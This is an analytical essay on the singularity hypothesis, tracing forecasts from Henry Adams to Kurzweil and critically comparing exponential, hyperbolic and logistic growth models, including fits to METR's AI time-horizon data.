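# The singularity hypothesis and the explanation of accelerating technological change

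## What the singularity hypothesis predicts about growth

The singularity hypothesis is the forecast that technological change will keep accelerating until it transforms human life beyond what anyone can now picture. Its best-known versions place the transformation in the first half of the twenty-first century and tie it to artificial intelligence (AI), because machines that can do research would speed up the development of better machines. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving well, for instance because its value grows without limit. Much of the case for the hypothesis consists of extrapolating measured trends, above all the long and regular improvement of computer hardware. Extrapolation extends a fitted curve without a model of what produces it, so it is only as reliable as the reasons for expecting the curve to hold.

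Writers have used "singularity" to mean different things, and only some of these are predictions about growth that can be checked against data.

### From coal output to superhuman machines

The American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration decades before the computer, in *A Law of Acceleration (1904)*, a chapter of his autobiography. He used the world's coal output to represent progress as a whole, and roughly estimated that it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He tried the same ratio on ocean steamers. Halving their 1905 figure of 30,000 horsepower once a decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he found accurate enough. He had no statistics for the time before 1820, so he assumed a slower doubling, every 25 or 50 years, back to 1400, remarking that the period mattered little once one admitted the acceleration. The law implied that every American alive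 in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. Adams allowed for other outcomes, and noted that if the mind grew like a vegetable it would have to reach its limits.

Five years later Adams proposed a steeper acceleration. In an essay dated January 1909, which his brother published after Adams's death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919), he divided history into phases and supposed that each lasts the square root of the number of years in the previous one. A religious phase of 90,000 years is followed by a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, then an electric phase of about seventeen and a half years and a last phase of about four, which would bring human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran a century longer, the end would come in about 2025.

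Adams said that he was guessing partly for amusement, and his forecast does depend on questionable choices. Moving one debatable boundary shifts the final date by a hundred years. Worse, the rule depends on the unit of time. If the 300 years are counted as 3,600 months, the next phase lasts 60 months, or five years instead of seventeen. Still, like many later forecasts, the essay describes great changes that come closer together as a date approaches. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, count Adams as a forerunner whom most accounts of the movement leave out.

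The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam was summarizing, so von Neumann may not have used those words, and the sentence gives no rate, date or cause.

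I. J. Good, a British mathematician and statistician, proposed a cause for accelerating growth. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could set a sufficiently good machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, which could do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His argument describes a feedback loop, in which a quantity affects its own later growth. It does not include figures for how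 much better each machine would be than its designer or how long the design would take, so it does not give a rate of growth.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to Good's argument. In a 1983 magazine piece, as Fisher and Severini recount, he argued that the singularity's arrival was more certain than the technical process that would cause it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, which had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Largely because of that trend, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty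 years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also described how the forecast could fail. If minds turned out to need far more computing power than most researchers supposed, he expected hardware performance to level off early in the 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the growing complexity of chip design. The world would have some very powerful machines and then an end of progress. This is more than most forecasters offer, since it ties the trend to something that sustains it, namely the automation of design work. (Another of his arguments, that competition would keep anyone from stopping, is about societies and not about hardware.)

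### Which meanings are forecasts about growth

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine meanings of "singularity" in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, and many writers mixed several of them. The last column of the table below separates claims about the speed of growth from the rest.

| Meaning | Claim | A proponent | About the speed of growth? |
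|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Yes |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology makes the next improvement come faster | Gary Flake, computer scientist | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good | Yes |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast at a finite date | Few, if any | Yes |
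| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the point where it starts to slow | Theodore Modis, physicist | Yes, including the slowdown |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis | Didier Sornette, physicist | Up to the crisis |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates a mind smarter than any human | Singularity Institute, a research group | No |
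| Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer allows any forecast | Vernor Vinge | No |
| Phase transition | Life or society passes into a new form of organisation | Valentin Turchin, cybernetician | No |

A claim of accelerating growth can be tested by measuring quantities such as the cost of computing or the output of an economy. A prediction horizon is a limit on what forecasters can know, and a phase transition is a change in the kind of society that results. Either could occur with growth at any speed, and a steep curve is little evidence for either.

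Superintelligence could emerge without any acceleration. Sandberg illustrates this with a sketch that he credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly from a very low level and eventually crosses the narrow human range. People notice differences near their own level much more readily than differences far below it, so they would perceive a sudden leap even though the machines had improved by the same amount every year.

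In a 2007 essay for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky complained that different meanings of "singularity" were being mixed. He reduced the field to three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon (Vinge's point about prediction) and the intelligence explosion. Their modest claims support one another, but their bold claims conflict. For example, a believer in accelerating change who predicts 2099 by extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both of the other schools, because the future should be unpredictable by then and research at machine speed should have broken the trend. So the trend is good evidence, at most, for the period before smarter-than-human AI arrives.

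The opposite mistake is to take the name literally. Almost nobody claims that a quantity becomes infinite, but Sandberg notes that some critics assume the idea requires this and dismiss it as unphysical. The growth claims all relate how much technology already exists to how fast more of it appears, and one short equation can express that relation.

### One equation and three kinds of growth

Let x be the level of technology or knowledge, on any scale that starts at 1. Then

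dx/dt = g · x^φ

The left side is the amount added per year. The constant g sets the initial speed. The exponent φ (phi), called the returns to knowledge, measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up or slows down the discovery of new knowledge. If φ = 0, people add the same amount every year, however much they already know. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier to find if φ is positive and harder if it is negative.

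The singularity debate is about the percentage growth rate. Dividing both sides by x shows that this rate equals g · x^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, the exponent is negative and the rate falls as x rises. If φ is 1, the rate stays at g. If φ is above 1, the rate rises with x. The table uses g = 0.02, so growth starts at 2% a year in each case.

| φ | Kind of growth | First three doublings, in years | Level after 45 years | Later course |
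|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slower than exponential | 41, 59, 83 | 2.1 | Grows without end at a falling rate |
| 1 | Exponential | 35, 35, 35 | 2.5 | Grows without end at 2% a year |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 25, 12.5, 6.25 | 10 | Infinite in year 50 |

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate per period, so the doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the level reached, so doubling times shrink and the formula gives an infinite value at a finite date, called the finite-time singularity. The last row shows how infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time. Each takes half as long as the one before, and 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + ... = 50.

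An exponent well below 2 is enough for growth to reach infinity in finite time. With φ = 1.1, the first doubling takes 33.5 years, compared with 34.7 in the exponential case, and the second takes about 31. Few historical records are good enough to tell the two apart, yet the formula reaches infinity in year 500, while the exponential never does. Sandberg reviewed dozens of models, and his most solid finding is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth.

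A narrow range of formulas between the two grow faster than any exponential but stay finite. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through some of them. If the amount added per year is x · (1 + ln x), where ln is the natural logarithm, the result is double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Doubling times shrink, but x is finite on every date. If the logarithm is squared, x becomes infinite at a finite date. "Faster than exponential" is therefore a weaker claim than "approaching a singularity", although writers on the subject often treat them as the same.

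### Why an exponential has no singular point

Ordinary exponential growth has no special date. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, written for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, computer scientist Ed Felten illustrates this with a bank account that earns 1% a year and doubles about every 70 years. The balance gets large, but it is finite on every date and grows by the same percentage every decade. The "knee" that people see in a plotted exponential is an effect of the scale, and it moves to the right when the curve is redrawn over twice the time span.

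So a forecaster cannot get a date from an exponential trend alone, and has to bring in a threshold from elsewhere. Vinge's threshold was the computing power of the human brain. Participants in a 1992 workshop he cites disagreed by many powers of ten about how much that was. A majority thought computers would reach it in ten to forty years. Some held that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which would have left the computers of the time as much as ten powers of ten short. If the threshold was that uncertain, a smooth hardware curve did little to make the date precise.

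### Why a formula that reaches infinity can fit for a while

Felten also doubted that much in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, objected in a comment under the post that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run. He pointed out that the annual growth rate of world population rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and then to 1%.

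Population is also the best-known case of growth described by a formula that reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the formula N = C/(T − t) to world population, where t is the date, C is a constant and T is the date on which the formula gives infinitely many people. This is the solution of the growth equation with φ = 2. The title of their paper gave T as Friday, 13 November 2026. Several later researchers confirmed that the formula fitted the historical record well. From about 1970, as Sandberg reports, the actual population fell below the curve, and on 13 November 2026 it was a little over eight billion.

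By the strict standard of the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, a failure of this kind counts against the model even for the centuries in which it fitted. In their view, a plausible account of knowledge must not produce infinite knowledge in finite time or have knowledge start from nothing at a finite date in the past. The first condition rules out φ above 1. The second rules out φ below 1, since the curve for φ = 0.5 in the table, run backwards, reaches zero a hundred years before the start. That leaves φ = 1, which would make exponential growth the only admissible law.

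Sandberg argues that a simple model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also gives infinite values when two point masses meet, but astronomers still use it because other forces take over long before then. Similarly, a hyperbolic formula can correctly describe the feedback that has driven growth so far without describing what will interrupt it. For population, the interruption was a limit on how many children families can have and how fast, however much food and technology there is. The physicist Sergey Kapitza showed that adding such a limit removes the infinity and keeps most of the earlier fit.

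Sandberg's position seems stronger, because a test that rejects two of the three kinds of growth before anyone has looked at data is a poor way to learn how knowledge grows. But if, as he holds, some unmodelled factor must take effect before the singular date T, we cannot use the formula to predict what that factor is or when it will act. The formula gives only the latest date by which it must fail, and for population it failed more than fifty years before T.

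### Growth with a ceiling

The usual candidate for such a factor is a limit of some sort, and the simplest way to write one down is the logistic equation:

dx/dt = r · (K − x) · x

Here K is the ceiling and r is a constant. While x is small, K − x is nearly equal to K, and the equation is almost the exponential one with growth rate r·K. As x approaches K, K − x shrinks towards zero, and so does growth. The yearly additions are largest when x is half of K, and the resulting curve is S-shaped.

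If a quantity initially grows at close to 2% a year and has a ceiling 100 times its starting level, its first doubling takes 35.2 years, half a year longer than with no ceiling. The second takes 35.7 years. The quantity reaches half its ceiling only in about year 230, and until well into the second century an observer with slightly noisy data would have no reason to suspect a ceiling.

Any technology made of matter must have a ceiling on its growth. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually outgrows a cube. It is less clear whether knowledge has a ceiling. The universe may hold only a finite number of useful facts, each harder to find than the last. K would then be the total there is to know, and the singularity would be the midpoint of a single S-curve,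 a brief transition from a world with little technology to one with nearly all of it. But nobody knows K, and a ceiling that is far enough away makes no difference to a forecast for this century.

### Moore's law

The trend that Vinge and most later forecasters relied on is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel. Strictly, it is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people also use the name loosely for any steady exponential improvement. Felten gives a common loose version, in which the speed and capacity of computers double every 18 months, or grow by about 60% a year. He calculates that fifty years of this growth make 33 doublings, roughly a ten-billion-fold increase. Doubling every two years for fifty years gives 25 doublings, an increase of about 34 million times. Writers often treat the two versions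 as interchangeable, although their results differ by a factor of about three hundred.

Each version of Moore's law describes a trend by giving its doubling time, which anyone who trusts the law can use to predict next year's value. An explanation would identify what engineers, firms and customers do that produces the doublings, in enough detail to show what would speed them up, slow them down or stop them.

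## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on speech recognition, thought that Moore's law had a deeper cause. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. Exponential growth makes a straight line on the logarithmic scale he used, but the points curved upwards because the growth was speeding up. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, so Kurzweil considered it one instance of a wider law that also governs the rest of technology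 and biological evolution.

### The argument

Kurzweil repeated the argument in his best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and in its 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to make the next. Life did this with DNA, and engineers do it when they design chips on computers.
2. As a process becomes more effective, people put more resources into it.
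3. Each particular method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve.
4. When a method nears its limit, another replaces it and starts a new S-curve.
5. So the process as a whole grows exponentially and, because of the added resources, faster than exponentially.

According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, Kurzweil's 2024 book applies the argument to AI, with machine-learning systems designing ever more powerful neural networks. He also extends it beyond technology, from the first atoms to a universe saturated with intelligence. Fisher and Severini trace how his writing turned an observation about computer hardware into a claim about destiny.

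### From the premises to a growth rate

Kurzweil's equations have three quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is the amount that people spend on computing. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows each year in proportion to the computing power in use. With constant spending, dW/dt = c₂V, and substituting for V gives

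dW/dt = c₁c₂ · W

This is the growth equation with φ = 1. Knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially, at the rate c₁c₂. To get the upward bend in his data, Kurzweil lets spending grow by a fixed percentage a year, N = e^(bt), and makes the yearly gain in knowledge proportional to spending times power:

dW/dt = c₁c₂ · e^(bt) · W

Now the percentage growth rate is c₁c₂ · e^(bt), which itself grows exponentially, so the result is double exponential growth. (The solution that Kurzweil printed simplifies to exp(Ct²), and Sandberg repeats it. In that formula the growth rate only rises by the same amount every year, which is slower. The correct solution has an exponential inside the exponential.)

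Sandberg questioned the assumption that spending, N, grows at a steady rate regardless of progress in computing. If better computers enrich the economy that pays for them, N should rise with W. Even a weak link, such as N = W^0.1, gives φ = 1.1 and makes growth hyperbolic.

| Spending on computing | Growth rate of knowledge | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Constant | Exponential |
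| Grows by a fixed percentage a year | Grows exponentially with time | Double exponential |
| Grows as knowledge grows | Rises with the level of knowledge | Hyperbolic, infinite at a finite date |

Kurzweil says that effectiveness attracts money, a feedback loop that leads to the last row of the table, but his equations leave the loop out. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, he said that it was hard to justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. He proposed growth proportional to x · log x, because a network with twice as many users serves twice as many people but is worth only logarithmically more to each of them. That also gives double exponential growth. He tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed unlikely, so he chose the equation partly for the outcome it predicts.

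A bigger problem is that the model doesn't fit the growth in spending. In the formula that Kurzweil fitted to the century's data, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a hundred years. In his model the growth rate rises exactly as fast as spending, so spending on computing should also have risen only 3.4-fold, or 1.2% a year. But he describes an industry that went from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in yearly revenue. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he also assumed that spending on computation would rise from over $100 billion a year to $1 trillion by 2030, or nearly 10% a year. In his model, a century of 10% growth in spending would cut a doubling time of three years to about two hours. Nothing like this has happened, so something missing from the model must offset most of the effect of the extra spending.

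### Testing the premises

Engineers use computers to design better computers, but how much this helps is an open question. Exponential growth follows only if doubling computing power doubles the speed at which knowledge grows. If doubling it makes research only 1.4 times as fast, φ is 0.5 and the growth rate falls forever, even with the feedback loop. Kurzweil's forecast depends on both this assumption and his assumption about V and W. He calls the latter conservative because separate innovations multiply one another's effects, but he gives no comparable argument that the speed at which knowledge grows is proportional to computing power.

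The premise about resources has held for computing so far, but it can't hold forever, because spending on computers can outgrow the economy only until it makes up a large part of it.

The S-curves are the least controversial part of Kurzweil's law. Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips to end by 2019. Modis (2012) argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that a series of S-curves also levels off as a whole.

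Kurzweil's forecast assumes that a new method always replaces an exhausted one. Otherwise, growth would level off as each method reached its limits. His evidence is that such a replacement has happened four times in computing. Kurzweil's *celebrating* (2020), a collection for the book's anniversary, contains the only cause he offers, which is that as a method matures, pressure builds for a successor and research money moves towards it. Usually the successor already works in some niche. For example, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios by about 1960, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and keep the vacuum.

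This explains why people search for a successor, but not why they find one. A better method has to be physically possible, and somebody has to get it working in time. Even timely replacement doesn't guarantee exponential growth. Suppose each method lasts twenty years. If each improves computers a hundredfold, growth is roughly exponential. If the first improves them a hundredfold, the second tenfold and the third threefold, growth slows even though each replacement arrives on time. Kurzweil needs each successor to improve computers by as large a factor as its predecessor did, and he gives no reason to expect this.

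Demand for improvement can also run out first. Modis points out that buyers no longer ask for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* suggests that Kurzweil chose examples that fit his law, because he does not mention the many technologies that have broken it.

Kurzweil answers critics who expect exponential growth to run out of resources by arguing that an evolutionary process has two nearly unlimited ones. Its own growing order supplies better tools at every stage, and the variety of its surroundings supplies new options. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but puts that limit more than a century away. This is a fair answer to the worry about resources, but it doesn't show whether the next method will be found.

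The computing record since 2001 is a partial test of Kurzweil's law. His fitted formula gives about 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000 for 2023, but according to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, even his own data fell two orders of magnitude short. In an interview on the American radio programme Science Friday, he gave the latest figure as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, about 80 times below the formula. He also called the record since 1939 "an absolutely straight line" on a logarithmic graph. The graph he showed in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity* has a 20-quadrillion-fold improvement between 1939 and 2023, or a doubling about every nineteen months for 84 years. This record fits ordinary exponential growth very well, but it no longer shows the upward bend that Kurzweil presented in 2001 as evidence of faster-than-exponential growth.

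### Lists of milestones

Technology as a whole has no price series, so Kurzweil used lists of major events instead. His chart plots each event's age against the time until the next event, with both scales logarithmic. The points fall roughly on a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Some objected that Kurzweil had chosen the events himself, and he replied that the line does not depend on his selection. When he plotted fifteen lists together, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, he got a thicker version of the same line.

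Theodore Modis, the physicist who gathered the data, has a lower opinion of it. He writes that only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One reached him without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One of the sources was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list included dates for the whole span from the Big Bang to the twentieth century.

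All the list-makers also compiled their lists within roughly the same few decades, so pooling the lists cannot remove their shared bias toward recent events, which people remember better and give more space. Modis concedes that this bias alone could produce the whole pattern. An acquaintance told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and should have been included, and Modis wondered whether anybody in a thousand years would know what either was.

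Kurzweil's kind of chart makes this bias look like a law. Suppose a chronicler remembers one great event from 8,000 years ago, one from 4,000, one from 2,000, and so on down to the last few years. The time from each event to the next is half the event's age, so the points lie on a straight line, and history seems to converge on the chronicler's own day. A chronicler with the same habits in 1500 would have drawn the same line, converging on 1500.

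Read literally, such a line describes hyperbolic growth with its singularity at the present. This differs from Kurzweil's stated rule that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. From that rule, he calculates that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, although no unit exists for measuring a year of progress.

### Two futures from the same dates

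In 2002 Modis grouped 302 entries from the lists into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to a cluster around 1995 that contains the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change in complexity a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is then a constant divided by that time, so his measure of complexity depends only on the spacing of the dates. An S-curve fitted the results only slightly better than an exponential, but the two curves gave very different dates for the next milestones.

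| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

In the exponential fit, each gap between milestones is a little under half as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2022. On the S-curve, change was fastest in the mid-1990s and has slowed since.

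The choice between the two depends on one decision about how to group milestones. Modis's last four gaps are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years, so the shrinking nearly stopped at the end, which favours the S-curve. But he put DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy and the Second World War into a single milestone around 1950 and gave the personal computer none. Kurzweil counts the personal computer separately, fourteen years before the Web. If the Web dates from 1990, that puts the personal computer in 1976, and the gaps after 1900 become 50, 26 and 14 years, each about half the one before.

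Other lists of events give other dates. Sandberg reports that Gerald Hawkins fitted a series to five "mindsteps" in human thought, with the next terms in 2021 and 2045 and a limit in 2053. Nottale and colleagues got a date of about 2080 from the economic crises of Western history. Robert Aunger, who studied how systems control flows of energy, found that the gaps between transitions shrank until about a century ago but have not shrunk since, which would rule out a technological singularity.

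### Counting milestones since 2000

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) revisits his two fits. The exponential fit predicted five new milestones by 2021, but he counts none. He writes that there have been many small ones, "but nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy".

That count rests on his judgment alone. He made the original milestones by clustering entries from other people's lists, but for the years since 2000 he collected no new lists and stated no rule for what qualifies. Smartphones, gene editing and generative AI are all plausible candidates. He allows that achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering could together make up one milestone around 2033, the date his S-curve requires, but he gives no reason for leaving AI out now if it can count as part of a cluster then. Without a stated rule, the count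 could be anywhere from zero to five, depending on who decides what is big enough.

The failed fit also differed from Kurzweil's forecast, putting the singularity more than twenty years before his date. But his rule that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade faces the same difficulty. If one paradigm shift occurred between 1950 and 1995, the rule implies about five more by 2021 and eight or nine by the end of 2026, and only a generous count would find that many.

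### 2029 and 2045

Like Vinge, Kurzweil needed thresholds to turn a trend into dates. In 2001 he estimated the human brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that perform 200 calculations per second. By his formula, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2023. In 2005 he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, showing intelligence indistinguishable from a person's. He has since made the stronger claim, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

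The date of 2045 depends on a larger threshold. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, Kurzweil expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computation. Each year's new machines would then perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, about what he had estimated for all human brains combined. He expected people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines. The amount of computation needed to transform society is a guess, and a different guess would change the date. According to La República's *Un científico predice una fusión entre la humanidad y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), Kurzweil's 2024 book keeps both dates. The article puts the expected gain by 2045 at about a millionfold, a thousandth of the earlier figure.

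With three years to go, Kurzweil's 2029 forecast looks much better than it did in 1999, when many experts thought it too bold. AI systems now do a growing share of the work in programming and scientific research, which makes scepticism much harder to defend than it was in 2005. The Australian economist John Quiggin remains unconvinced. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, October 2026), he reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil and wrote that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away.

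Still, human-level AI in 2029 would not by itself confirm the law. Hardware fell far short of Kurzweil's 2001 projection, and his date survived partly because he also lowered his estimate of the computing power needed. On Science Friday, he said that matching human beings takes about a trillion calculations per second, one twenty-thousandth of his 2001 figure. (If he meant a trillion per dollar, $1,000 would buy a twentieth of the 2001 figure.) He had also expected the software to come mainly from scanning and copying the brain, but the language models behind the recent advances learned from huge amounts of text. He was partly right about this, since he also predicted in 2001 that computers would read the world's literature.

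His models have also led to clearly wrong predictions. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil predicted that computers would "disappear" by 2009 because glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina.

The 2045 forecast has much less evidence to support it. Kurzweil expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to link neurons to outside computers in the 2040s and 2050s, after a first direct connection in the 2030s. C5N's *Aseguran que la fusión entre el cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial* reports that in 2026 people with paralysis controlled a digital avatar's speech and gestures through brain interfaces. Current trials aim to restore lost abilities in patients, and no existing device can circulate in the brain and make a healthy person more intelligent.

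## Why the same data fit different curves

Modis's exponential and logistic curves both fitted the dates of past milestones, yet their predictions for the next one differed by 24 years. Milestone lists are poor data, but better data would not have solved the problem. The early part of a logistic curve is almost exponential, so nobody can tell from that part alone which curve a quantity is following.

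### How closely a logistic follows an exponential

Let E be the value of an exponential and K the ceiling of the logistic curve that starts out along it. The logistic curve has the value K·E/(K + E). It lies below the exponential by the fraction E/(K + E), which is also the fraction of its ceiling that it has reached. So a quantity at 2% of its ceiling is 2% below the exponential, and one at half its ceiling is 50% below. The table uses a ceiling of 100 and counts time in doublings of the exponential.

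| Doublings before (−) or after (+) the midpoint | Exponential | Logistic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 1.5% |
| −4 | 6.25 | 5.88 | 6% |
| −2 | 25 | 20 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| +2 | 400 | 80 | 80% |

If the measurements are accurate to within 5%, the curves become distinguishable about four doublings before the midpoint. If the measurements can be off by a factor of two, the gap is no larger than the error even at the midpoint. In practice the curves become distinguishable later still, because an analyst doesn't know the true exponential and will fit a slightly slower one through the middle of the points.

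The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate. When the exponential reaches 5, a logistic with a ceiling of 100 is at 4.76, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 is at 4.98. A 4% error in the data is enough to change the estimated ceiling tenfold.

A logistic curve becomes easier to identify after its midpoint, when the percentage growth rate has fallen to less than half its early value and the quantity can no longer double.

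### Modis's argument from competition

Modis argues that anything growing under competition must end in an S-curve, and he rests his case on this argument rather than on goodness of fit. A species in a new habitat multiplies in proportion to its numbers while food is plentiful. Later its members compete for what is left, so growth also depends on how much room remains. Multiplying those two factors gives the logistic equation. Modis applies the same reasoning to products that compete for customers and to technologies that compete for use. On this view, every exponential in nature is the early part of an S-curve, and people who expect a singularity have mistaken that early part for the whole curve.

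Competition is a plausible mechanism where we can identify who is competing for what. It gives a good reason to expect a ceiling, K, but does not determine how high it is. A biologist can estimate K for a species from the food supply, independently of the growth curve. Without such outside knowledge, K has to be estimated by fitting the curve to the growth data.

In 2005 Modis forecast that internet use in the United States would level off near 72% of the population, but it later reached about 92%. This should have been an easy case for a logistic forecast, because a share of a population has a known upper limit and well over half of Americans were already online, far past the fitted curve's midpoint of 36%. The forecast probably failed because the niche grew, as phones and new services gave people reasons to go online that they had not had in 2005. A logistic curve cannot represent that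 growth because its ceiling, K, is constant.

### METR's time horizons

The same problem is central to a dispute about AI, where nobody knows of any limit like the 100% of a population. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they estimated how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Task length is the time skilled people need, not the time the AI takes.

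Scores on an ordinary test must level off by 100% however much the models improve, but a time horizon has no built-in maximum. METR plotted the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates, and the points lay close to a straight line, which meant that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR extended the line and predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

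METR also tried a linear and a hyperbolic curve, and both fitted much worse than the exponential. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects a logistic curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings when only the early part of the curve is fitted. This is a good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling, but it isn't evidence that growth has no ceiling.

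### A midpoint in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic (sigmoid) curve to METR's data for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, where growth is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025. If that was right, growth had already begun to slow.

They built a second model, which treats a system's ability as the product of two components, the base model trained on large amounts of text and the ability to reason step by step, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. When each component follows its own S-curve, the base component passes its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. This model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, after which the two-component model levels off and METR's keeps climbing.

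The table gives the mean squared error of each curve on the models it was fitted to. The square root is the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two components, both sigmoid | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two components, both flexible splines | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 |

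Ge and colleagues warn against concluding from this comparison that the sigmoid is the best model. All the errors are in-sample, meaning they measure how well each curve fits the data used to draw it. The sigmoid and the two-component models have more adjustable parameters than METR's line. The curves were also fitted by different criteria, so Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say their purpose is to show how fragile the forecasts of it are.

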